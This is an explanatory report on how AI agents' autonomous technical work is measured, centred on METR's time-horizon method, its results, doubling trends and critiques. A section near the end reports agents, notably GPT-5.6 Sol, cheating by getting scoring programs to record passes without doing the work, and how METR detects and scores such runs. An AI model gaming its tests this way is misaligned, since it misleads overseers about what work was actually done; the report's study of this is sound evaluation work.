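# How much technical work frontier AI models complete without human correction

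## What it means to finish technical work without correction

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a terminal, a file editor or a web browser, that takes many steps towards a goal a person has given it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines an agent in nearly the same way, as an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages to other agents. The model is connected to its tools by ordinary software called a harness, also known as a scaffold. The harness gives the model its instructions, carries out the actions it requests and returns the results, repeating this until the model stops or reaches a limit. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are both harnesses. METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks, picks a harness for each model and adjusts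 it to remove spurious failures before the real test, so its scores measure the model and harness together.

The technical work covered here is mostly software engineering, such as fixing a reported bug, adding a feature, or moving a program to a new version of a library. In many projects the result is a pull request, a set of proposed edits that the code's maintainers can merge or send back. Machine-learning research includes much of the same work, plus choosing experiments and interpreting them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) makes the same distinction, classing writing code, building infrastructure and overseeing training runs as engineering, and deciding what to run and what the results mean as research. The work covered here also includes data analysis and mathematics. These kinds of work differ a good deal in how easy they are to check. A program can run tests on a bug fix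 or verify a proof written in a formal language, but no program can settle whether an experiment was worth running.

Developers, evaluators and working engineers all now claim that agents finish technical work by themselves. The meaning of this claim depends on what they counted, what they accepted as finished, and what people did while the agents worked.

### Five quantities

Human time measures a task's size by how long a skilled person would need to do it, whoever ends up doing it. For most of the tasks used in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR paid professionals to attempt the work and took the geometric mean of the successful times, so two engineers who needed four hours and nine hours would give a human time of six hours (the square root of 4 × 9). Because those professionals had little background on each task, METR thinks its figures probably overstate the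 time an expert would need. It suggests reading a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer, not for someone who already knows the project.

Run time is how long the agent itself works. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, though the ratio varies with the model, the task and the setup. Organisations also measure run time differently. Anthropic measures single turns in Claude Code, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, so a long job in which Claude asks three questions counts as four shorter turns. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) instead adds up all agent run time and reports 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in OpenAI's research organisation in mid-August 2026. That total includes time from agents running in parallel, whether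 or not they make progress.

Human time and run time are easy to confuse because both are measured in hours. OpenAI reported that over half of successful "4-8 hour tasks", where the hours were estimates of how long a person would take, had involved at least one intervention. Fortune (2026) wrote that the tasks "took agents between four and eight hours". If agents are several times faster than people, many of those runs may have lasted an hour or two. A reader of the Fortune version would picture an agent working alone for most of a day, but the figure is not evidence of that.

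A success rate is the share of attempts that meet some standard, so interpreting it requires knowing the standard and the mix of tasks. METR's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long the task takes humans, at which a fitted curve predicts that a model will succeed half the time (or 80% of the time, in a stricter version). A model can have a 50% success rate overall while its chance of success varies widely from task to task. On tasks that take humans 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

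An intervention is any point at which a person corrects, redirects or takes over from an agent during a task. OpenAI counts interventions separately from success, so a task can be successful even if the agent needed help. Anthropic includes them in its definition of success for internal Claude Code sessions. Another copy of Claude grades the record of each session and marks it successful only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without requiring corrections. The two companies' success rates are therefore not comparable, and the same work would tend to have a higher success rate under OpenAI's rule.

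The last measure is the share of an organisation's output that it attributes to AI. Anthropic attributes more than 80% of the lines of code it merged in May 2026 to Claude. This figure counts lines rather than tasks, and it doesn't measure how often an engineer stepped in before the merge. Another kind of share is based on ratings of whole categories of work. In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and development and rated each from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (autonomous, with little or no human involvement). Anthropic has since applied the scale to its own work. Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* (September 2026) that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, which corresponds to level 4. Epoch defines that level as AI completing most of the task from a high-level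 request while a human "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs", so work led by AI can still include human corrections. Raj also reported that Claude had not reached level 5 in any area Anthropic measured.

### Three standards of success

The easiest standard to apply is whether the code passes tests. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, gives a model an open-source codebase and a real bug report, then grades the model's fix by running the project's own tests. This grading is quick and repeatable, but it checks only the behavior that the tests cover.

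Acceptance is the decision, by someone who needs the work, that it can be used as delivered. To see how far this departs from passing tests, METR (2026) had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 AI-written changes without telling them who or what had written each one. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke unrelated code or did not fix the problem at all. That estimate already allows for fussy or inconsistent reviewing, which was considerable: the maintainers would have merged only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had in fact merged years before. It also comes from models released up to late 2025, and each agent had a single attempt with no feedback, a condition that human contributors rarely face. METR accordingly does not treat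 the rejections as a limit on what the models can do. (The error can run the other way too. When maintainers looked at changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, they found one issue where the tests had turned down valid work.)

Finished work may still need correction after people start to depend on it. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) followed 4,505 agent-written changes for 30 days after they were merged into popular open-source projects. For 22.9% of them, a later bug fix touched at least one of the same files. Such a fix may not repair anything the agent did, and after checks by human annotators and a model judge, 4.5% of the changes had a verified fix, meaning one that repaired the specific change the agent had made. Over a period that the data covered for both groups, 3.68% of agents' changes and 2.34% of people's had a verified fix. In a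 separate comparison within the 218 projects that had merged work from both, the odds of a verified fix were an estimated 1.62 times as high for agents' changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). So agents' merged work needed repair more often than people's, but rarely in either case, at least within a month. These agents date from December 2024 to July 2025 and are old by now. The agent that had written the faulty change also opened 69.6% of the verified fixes, although a person may have noticed the fault and asked for the repair.

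Published studies have given contradictory answers about how long agents' code survives before somebody modifies it. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reanalysed 854,139 lines from 215 projects in 88 ways. Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot, went unmodified for longer than human code whichever method was used, though the size of the difference varied. For Devin, which its maker sells as fully autonomous, the result depended on the method. In 15 of 22 analyses that compared code across projects and treated each line as independent evidence, people and agents modified Devin's code sooner than human code. Only 3 gave that result after accounting for the fact that a single edit often changes many lines of one project together, and shuffled labels produced about as many. Survival is also an imperfect measure of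 whether code needed correction, because code can stay untouched for years when nobody uses it.

### Approving, reviewing and correcting

Scales of automation are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for the remote operation of undersea vehicles. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A collaborator can edit the agent's work or take it over at any point. An approver mostly gives or withholds permission, and an observer can only watch and press an off switch.

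Correction differs from approval and review because the work would have come out worse, or not at all, without it. By default, Claude Code asks for the user's approval before each step, and a user who says yes forty times has been present throughout but hasn't changed the work. Feng and colleagues ask how a designer can prevent such "meaningless approvals" from a user who has stopped paying attention. Review happens after the work is done and takes a skilled person's time even when they find nothing wrong.

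An agent that needs approval at every step can still produce work that needs no correction, while one that runs unattended overnight can produce work that an engineer has to rewrite. Counting how often people are involved would correctly rank the second agent as more autonomous, but it would not show that its work had to be rewritten.

Interruptions are also an imprecise measure of corrections. When Anthropic had Claude classify why users interrupt Claude Code, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Other users stopped it because it was slow or doing too much (17%), because they already had enough help to continue alone (7%), or because they had changed their minds about the requirements (5%). Agents also stop on their own to ask questions. Answering a question doesn't count as an intervention here, but the person still makes a decision that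 the agent did not, and it's hard to say what would have happened without it.

### One job under each measure

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to make a data-import program accept a second file format, a job that would take her six hours. Twenty minutes in, she notices that the agent is rewriting a component that other teams rely on, and tells it to leave that component alone. The agent stops 30 minutes later with every test passing. A colleague reviews the change, finds that it duplicates existing code in the project, and sends it back.

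| Measure | What it records for this job |
| --- | --- |
| Human time | Six hours |
| Run time, whole job | 50 minutes, or about a tenth of an agent-workday |
| Run time by turn, as Anthropic counts it | Two turns, of 20 and 30 minutes |
| Passing tests | Success |
| Success and interventions counted separately, as at OpenAI | A 4–8 hour task with one intervention; a success if the tests decide the outcome |
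| Success without corrections, as in Anthropic's sessions | Failure |
| Acceptance by a reviewer | Not accepted as delivered |
| Holding up in later use | No result, since nobody has merged it |
| AI's share of merged code | No lines yet |

The table has no row for time-horizon tests because nobody redirects the agent during METR's tests, so this job could not have occurred in one. Without redirection, the agent might have broken the shared component and failed, or rewritten it competently and passed. We cannot tell from the record of the assisted run which would have happened.

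The next day's events change several rows. If the engineer gives the reviewer's comments to the agent, that counts as a second intervention. If the agent then fixes its 400 lines and the colleague merges them, all 400 count as written by AI. If the engineer rewrites 80 of them herself, the AI share is 80%. In both cases the AI share is high, even though the agent did not complete the job unassisted.

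A manager deciding how many engineers to hire needs to know how much human work remains. The agent was 7.2 times faster than the engineer (50 minutes against 360). But suppose she spent 70 minutes instructing the agent and repairing its work, and her colleague spent 30 minutes reviewing it. The job would then take 100 minutes of people's time, and the engineer's 360 minutes is only 3.6 times as long. Faster agents wouldn't shorten the 30 minutes of review. Anthropic says that human code review has already become a bottleneck in its own work.

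Oversight here depended on the engineer happening to be looking at minute 20. Anthropic argues in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* that good oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, not approving every action. That seems like a sensible middle ground between constant approval and no supervision, but it gets harder when an organisation runs three agent-workdays for each human workday.

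These distinctions matter most to forecasters. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1964 that a smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion". *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes some observers who see the start of such a feedback loop in how AI companies use AI now, and others who see only tools in work that people still direct. Which group is right depends partly on whether models are coming to need less human redirection like that at minute 20. Epoch AI complains that the trends forecasters extend, including METR's time horizon, come from what is easy to measure. The tests include fine-tuning a small model, but not coordinating five projects at once across a million lines of code with no clear criterion of success.

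## Time-horizon tests and their results

The time-horizon trend that forecasters extend comes from a test in which AI agents work without human help. Kwa, West and colleagues devised the test at METR and described it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They needed it because existing benchmarks could not compare models as far apart as GPT-2 (2019) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) on one scale. They timed people on tasks of very different lengths, ran the models on the same tasks, and worked out the task length at which each model succeeds half the time.

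### Choosing tasks and timing people

The 2025 suite had 170 tasks from three collections. Sixty-six were single steps of a developer's work, each lasting one to 30 seconds, which METR wrote to test models from before 2023. Another 97 came from HCAST, a set of software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. The other seven were the eight-hour machine-learning problems in the RE-Bench benchmark.

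One three-second task is to pick out the shell script from four file names. In a nine-minute task, the agent fixes a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation. In a 56-minute task, it writes a script to convert data between two formats, working out the rules from examples. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30, by writing code for a graphics processor. Kwa and colleagues think the shortest tasks that could be worthwhile projects on their own take about an hour, so horizons well below that cover only parts of jobs.

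A program scores every task, so the suite leaves out work that only a person could judge. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) works best on tasks that can be scored automatically. Models may therefore do better on these tasks than on other work of the same length.

The professionals who set the human times averaged about five years' experience and made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. According to *Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR paid them extra for speed or success, and an attempt failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or reached the eight-hour limit. On the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. For 21 tasks, METR had to rely on researchers' estimates of the human time.

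METR leaves failed attempts out when it calculates how long tasks take humans. This probably makes some tasks look shorter than they are, since a person who gave up after six hours would have needed longer to finish. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that accounting for failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28–47%.

Time horizons also depend heavily on whose time METR measures. In a small experiment with METR's own pull requests, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix an issue as the people who maintained the code. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would have predicted. At those ratios, a job that takes a contractor 12 hours would take a maintainer between 40 minutes and about two and a half hours.

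### Running and scoring the agents

METR first chooses a harness using a small, separate set of tasks, then runs the agent several times on each task in the main set. Kwa and colleagues used eight runs per task. METR now describes using six, each with a limit on time and on the amount of text the model can process. People review any runs that look like cheating before METR counts the scores. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

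METR scores each run as a pass or a fail. Many tasks have only those two outcomes, but for tasks with a graded score, METR set the pass mark at a human level. In HCAST, the mark is the same target the timed professionals worked toward, and in RE-Bench it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. A run that would have succeeded with one hint counts as a fail, the same as a run that made no progress.

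Some of the improvement over time has come from agents getting past their own mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. In 12 of its failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, so a person would have had to step in. o1 did this in only two of its failures, but it gave up too early in 16, compared with eight for GPT-4. The two sets of failures aren't quite alike, because o1 passed more of the easier tasks and so failed on harder ones.

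### Fitting the curve

METR now has a human time for each task and a success rate for each model on it. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and METR describes the fall with a logistic curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log2 h − log2 t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%. Because of the logarithms, each doubling of the task's length multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, exp(−b).

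For each model, a program searches for the h and b that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Some tasks come in families of up to 20 similar tasks. METR reduces their influence by dividing each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours (both figures are invented). An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, and 50% means odds of 1 to 1. Task length doubles three times between 1.5 and 12 hours, and the odds fall by a factor of four, so b, the drop in log-odds per doubling, is (ln 4)/3, or about 0.46. The curve then gives the predicted success rate for any other task length.

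| Human time of the task | Predicted success |
| --- | --- |
| 45 minutes | 86% |
| 1.5 hours | 80% |
| 3 hours | 72% |
| 6 hours | 61% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 39% |
| 48 hours | 28% |

The model's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. It has a better than one in three chance of completing a task twice as long as its horizon, but it also fails about one in seven 45-minute tasks.

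An engineer who wants to stop checking the agent's work might care more about the 95% horizon. A 95% success rate means odds of 19 to 1, which the logistic curve reaches ln 19 / 0.46, or about 6.4, doublings below 12 hours, at roughly 9 minutes. This estimate extrapolates well beyond the two points used to fit the curve, and it depends heavily on the curve's shape. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) includes several alternatives. A Weibull curve, which predicted unseen results about as well as the logistic did, puts the 95% horizon at 6 minutes when drawn through the same two points. A Cauchy curve, which allows for many more failures on easy tasks, puts it at three seconds.

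METR doesn't report 99% horizons, partly because measuring them directly would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

Failures on easy tasks also affect the estimates for long tasks. As an experiment, METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Without the occasional failures on short tasks, the fitted curve was steeper and reached 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

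### The results from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

METR has changed the measurement twice, so there are three sets of figures that should not be mixed. The first change, *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Only five of those 31 long tasks had measured human times, and the others had estimates. METR also moved its tests to Inspect, software from the UK AI Security Institute, but this made little difference to the horizons.

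The second change, on 3 March 2026, corrected a mistake in the fitting. METR's program had penalized steep slopes, so every curve came out slightly too flat. A strong model passes most of the tasks in the suite, and a flatter curve through those successes falls to 50% at a longer task length. The mistake had therefore lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to shorten those of weak ones. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and generally raised 80% horizons.

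The correction affected Claude Opus 4.6, among other models. METR's original February estimate of its time horizon was 14.5 hours (akimakimov, 2026, *AGI Progress Journal*), and the corrected estimate is 11 hours 59 minutes.

The table below lists the three sets separately. The first two columns of results come from METR's January comparison, except for the February values for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which come from akimakimov. Most of the last column comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), which gives METR's figures in round numbers. METR's confidence intervals are in brackets where available.

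| Model and release | 170 tasks, before correction | 228 tasks, before correction | 228 tasks, after correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 min (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9) | 4 min |
| o1, December 2024 | – | – | 40 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 56 min (28–94) | 60 min (32–106) | – |
| o3, April 2025 | 94 min (48–165) | 121 min (74–201) | – |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 138 min (68–281) | 214 min (117–480) | 3 h |
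| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 289 min (110–1,268) | 320 min (170–729) | – |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | – | 6.6 h | about 6 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | – | 14.5 h | 12 h (5–66 h) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early), added May 2026 | – | – | at least 16 h |

The figure for Claude Mythos Preview is only a lower bound, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

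METR calculates the intervals by randomly resampling the task families, tasks and runs many times and refitting the curve each time. Adding more long tasks helped narrow the interval for Claude Opus 4.5, whose upper limit fell from 4.4 times the estimate on the old suite to 2.3 times on the new one. But the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 still runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein, quoted by Lee, stresses that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

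A few tasks can change the estimate substantially. When METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon without the 34 publicly available tasks, it fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the removed tasks included a few RE-Bench problems on which the model had done far better than Claude Opus 4.5. A model may have seen the answers to public tasks in training, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on any of them. METR thinks the high scores are probably real, and notes that the model is generally good at this type of optimisation problem.

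Horizons are much shorter at an 80% success rate. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's 80% figures on the original suite as 25 minutes for GPT-5 and 20 minutes each for o3 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5's 50% horizon at the time was 2 hours 17 minutes, about five and a half times as long. Kwa and colleagues had found a gap of four to six times in earlier models. If agents had a constant chance of failing for each minute a task takes a human, the gap would be about three times. A wider gap makes sense if tasks of equal length differ a lot in difficulty, as METR's results for GPT-5 on tasks of around two hours suggest.

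The gap looks even wider for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's corrected fit puts its 80% horizon at a little over an hour and its 50% horizon at 12 hours. METR thinks other reasonable fits could make recent models' 80% horizons up to twice as long. Even so, someone who wants the agent to succeed without help four times out of five would be limited to tasks that take a newcomer to the project about one or two hours.

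### How fast the horizon doubles

Published doubling times range from under three months to about seven. Most come from METR. They are based on different models and tasks, so they don't contradict each other. The last column converts each one into growth per year.

| Doubling time | Confidence interval | Tasks | Models in the fit | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 207 days | 166–240 | 170 | 2019 to early 2025 | 3.4 times |
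| 196 days | 162–223 | 170 | 2019 to late 2025 | 3.6 times |
| 165 days | 129–211 | 170 | 2023 to late 2025 | 4.6 times |
| 131 days | 107–161 | 228 | 2023 to late 2025 | 6.9 times |
| 109 days | – | 170 | 2024 to late 2025 | 10 times |
| 89 days | – | 228 | 2024 to late 2025 | 17 times |

Starting the fit later shortens the doubling time on both suites, which suggests that progress sped up. The doubling time also depends on the tasks. Since 2023, it is 165 days on the old suite and 131 days on the new one. The new tasks lowered GPT-4's horizon and raised those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, so the measured improvement from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 54-fold to 91-fold. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

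The doubling time of about four months matches the 131-day fit (4.3 months). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes it to METR's original plot, but that plot showed a doubling every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days, and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets.

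All the doubling times in the table predate the March correction, which raised the estimates for weak models and lowered those for strong ones, and so should have made growth look a little slower. The corrected figures allow a rough check. The time horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, doubling about every 190 days. It then rose to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling about every 102 days. Given the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, the second doubling time could be anywhere from 64 to 147 days, so the acceleration since late 2024 looks real, though three models are limited evidence. Lee argued in April that the latest jump might be a statistical artefact.

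These calculations treat every doubling of the time horizon as an equal step, which may be wrong. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In the new fit, tasks that take humans about 30 minutes were hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

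This matters for the 89-day figure because METR's new suite gives GPT-4o, from May 2024, a horizon of about 6 minutes, so a trend that starts there includes some easy doublings. The growth from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6 doesn't include them, since o1's horizon was already over 30 minutes.

Errors in the human times seem to affect the trend less than they affect the horizons of individual models. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3 but leave the slope of the trend unchanged. The doubling time could change if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, because those tasks would then look too short compared with the easy ones. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

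Kwa and colleagues also measured the horizon on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the SWE-bench bug reports. It doubled about every 70 days there, compared with every 143 days on their own suite for models from 2024. They suspect that the SWE-bench time estimates, which assume an engineer who already knows the code, understate how long the easier tasks would take a contractor. They also rated the longer tasks in their suite on 16 signs of messiness, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Models scored lower on the messier tasks, but their scores rose at a similar rate on the messier and less messy ones.

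Forecasts depend heavily on the assumed doubling time. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, a horizon of one working month (167 hours) is 3.8 doublings away. It would arrive in April 2028 if each doubling took 207 days, in June 2027 at 131 days, and in January 2027 at 89 days. Kwa and colleagues made a similar extrapolation in 2025 and got a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends the trend in this way for both 50% and 80% horizons, with one line starting in 2019 and another in 2023. It excludes models with horizons above 16 hours. Its error bands account only for the choice of models. They omit the choice of tasks, which METR considers the largest source of uncertainty in the horizons, so the true range of dates is wider than the bands.

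So far, forecasts based on the slower trend have proved too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes one from early 2026, when Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon, about five hours. The trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. The forecaster predicted 24, with a 20% chance of less than about 15. Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours a month later, and by May Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16.

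### Estimates since September 2026

METR has moved away from the 228-task suite when testing newer models. It had 10 business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 before the September release and used five tasks to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research (METR, 2026). One task was a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Anthropic did not pay for the evaluation, but it could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

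On 20 November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks far longer than any in the earlier suite, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The summary gives no horizon for any particular model. Because the tasks have changed again, new figures can't safely be compared directly with Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours.

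*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested how long a task OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do without first writing out its reasoning (its "chain of thought", or CoT). The estimate is probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a full range of 8 minutes to an hour. The range is wide because Astra was close to the top of that test suite too. The UK AI Security Institute got 30 minutes for the same ability using only mathematics problems. Comparing these figures with METR's would misleadingly make Astra look weaker than models from 2025, because METR's agents can reason at length, use tools and try again after a mistake.

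## What time-horizon scores leave uncertain

Most of the problems that critics have found would change the level of METR's time-horizon curve but leave its growth rate roughly the same. If METR's method makes every time horizon three times too long, Claude Opus 4.6 can manage four-hour tasks, not 12-hour ones, and forecasters who rely on the chart should push their dates back by about seven months (1.6 doublings of 131 days each). A mistake about the growth rate is more serious because it compounds. Over two years, a horizon that doubles every 131 days grows about 48-fold, while one that doubles every 207 days grows about 12-fold.

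### Too few long tasks

Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take a person 16 hours or more, and the longest take about 30 hours. In one long METR task, a programmer has to match payments from different time zones and in different currencies without processing any twice. *The latest AI scaling graph*, a 2025 essay by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, gives the specification's length as 3,000 words and the recorded human time as 23 hours 37 minutes.

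METR can locate a model's horizon only if the model passes some tasks and fails others. When a model passes nearly every task in METR's suite, the confidence interval widens, whereas scores on an ordinary benchmark, as Lee explains, bunch up near the maximum. METR runs each task six times, which gives it about 30 runs per model on tasks of 16 hours or more. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the original estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to something like eight or 20.

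METR itself warns about measurements above 16 hours, and when it released the 228-task suite, METR (2026) expected to change its methods again to keep up with the models. Timing people on longer tasks is expensive, though. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee puts the cost of one person's attempt at a 160-hour task at $8,000 or more. In the 2025 data, METR had about three successful attempts per task, and roughly half of all attempts succeeded. At that rate, getting three successful attempts at one 160-hour task would take six people, each with four free weeks, and up to $48,000. METR has mostly relied on estimates instead, which is why so few of its long tasks have measured human times.

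*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a 2026 forum post, calls for tasks of 16 hours to five days and asks why METR had added so few. It also complains that METR does not test Claude Code or Codex, and it credits improvements in those products with much of the progress that engineers noticed between April and December 2025. If METR's harnesses had fallen behind the commercial ones, the newest measured horizons would be too short, and the true trend would be steeper than the measured one. But METR can choose both products as harnesses, and its *Notes* list horizon measurements that Nikola Jurkovic made with them in February 2026.

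METR also warns readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models, and lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon.

### Scoring runs in which the agent cheated

The ceiling matters most for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR assessed in June 2026. METR estimates the model's 50% horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scores the runs in which the model cheated. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

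Cheating here means getting the scoring program to record a pass without doing the work the task is meant to test. METR looks for such runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. A run with cheating could in principle count as a failure, which would lower the time-horizon estimate, count as a pass, which would raise it, or be left out of the analysis.

None of the options measures ability quite correctly. Counting a cheating run as a failure may be too harsh, because the agent might have been able to do the task honestly. Dropping the run could be too generous if agents cheat mostly on tasks they can't otherwise do, since the remaining runs would then be on easier tasks. Failure seems the most sensible score for measuring how much work gets done without correction, because a person would have to notice the cheating and have the work redone.

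The highest of the three estimates is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings, or about 20 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. The two higher estimates are far longer than the longest task in the suite, so they depend on the fitted curve continuing into a range where METR has no data. Depending on the scoring rule, an analyst could use GPT-5.6 Sol to argue that growth had stalled since Claude Opus 4.6 or that it had sped up enormously.

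### Whose working time METR measured

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks the human completion times are the weakest part of the method. For HCAST, the largest source of METR's tasks, 140 engineers made 563 attempts. METR found them mainly through its employees' professional networks, and they typically had more than three years' experience or a degree from one of the world's top 100 universities. Witkin argues that about three people per task, drawn from one social circle, can't represent software engineers in general.

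Witkin also objects that METR paid by the hour, which rewards slow work. The bonuses he describes partly offset this incentive. Anyone who succeeded got half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time people spent on the task, and the fastest person also got their full hourly rate multiplied by that average. On a task that averages five hours, an engineer on $80 an hour would get $200 for succeeding and another $400 for being fastest. Working an extra hour would earn her $80 but put the $400 at risk. Working slowly would therefore lose money for somebody with a good chance of finishing first, but not for somebody with no chance, so Witkin may still be right about part of the sample.

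METR does not claim to have timed the average engineer, and it thinks experts who know the project would need less time than its figures. For many tasks, it had no valid timing and used an expert's estimate instead. Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen put the share at 29% of the 228 tasks, or about 66.

These are good reasons to doubt that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is 12 hours rather than six or 20, but weaker reasons to doubt the doubling time. When ErnestScribbler accounted for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, the horizons' confidence intervals widened by only 14% and the doubling time hardly changed. Only a bias that differed between short and long tasks would change the doubling time.

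Marcus and Davis praise the care METR took over its tasks but reject the premise that human time measures how hard a task is for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian checked this premise by estimating each task's difficulty from the AIs' results. Human time was a good guide to difficulty overall, except between two and 30 minutes, where difficulty stayed roughly flat as human time increased. So the premise holds up reasonably well for METR's tasks, but these data don't show whether it holds for tasks that take weeks.

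### Tidy tasks

Besides automatic scoring, Kwa and colleagues listed four ways in which their tasks differ from real work, and Witkin quotes them all. The agent does not have to cooperate or compete with anyone. Few tasks require it to use a limited resource efficiently, and few penalize a single mistake heavily. The environment usually stays the same unless the agent changes it.

When METR split its longer tasks by messiness, no model in the 2025 paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. It would have been a useful corrective, but a success rate over tasks of many different lengths isn't a time horizon, and the models were from early 2025 or before. Scores rose at a similar rate on both halves, so messiness seems to lower scores without slowing their improvement.

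METR itself calls its tasks much "cleaner" than real labour and says that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. The maintainers' rejections of code that passed its tests also suggest this. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but it expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. In its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR wrote that agents rarely perform as well in real settings as on benchmarks. It therefore treats its benchmark estimates as rough upper bounds on what agents can do in practice.

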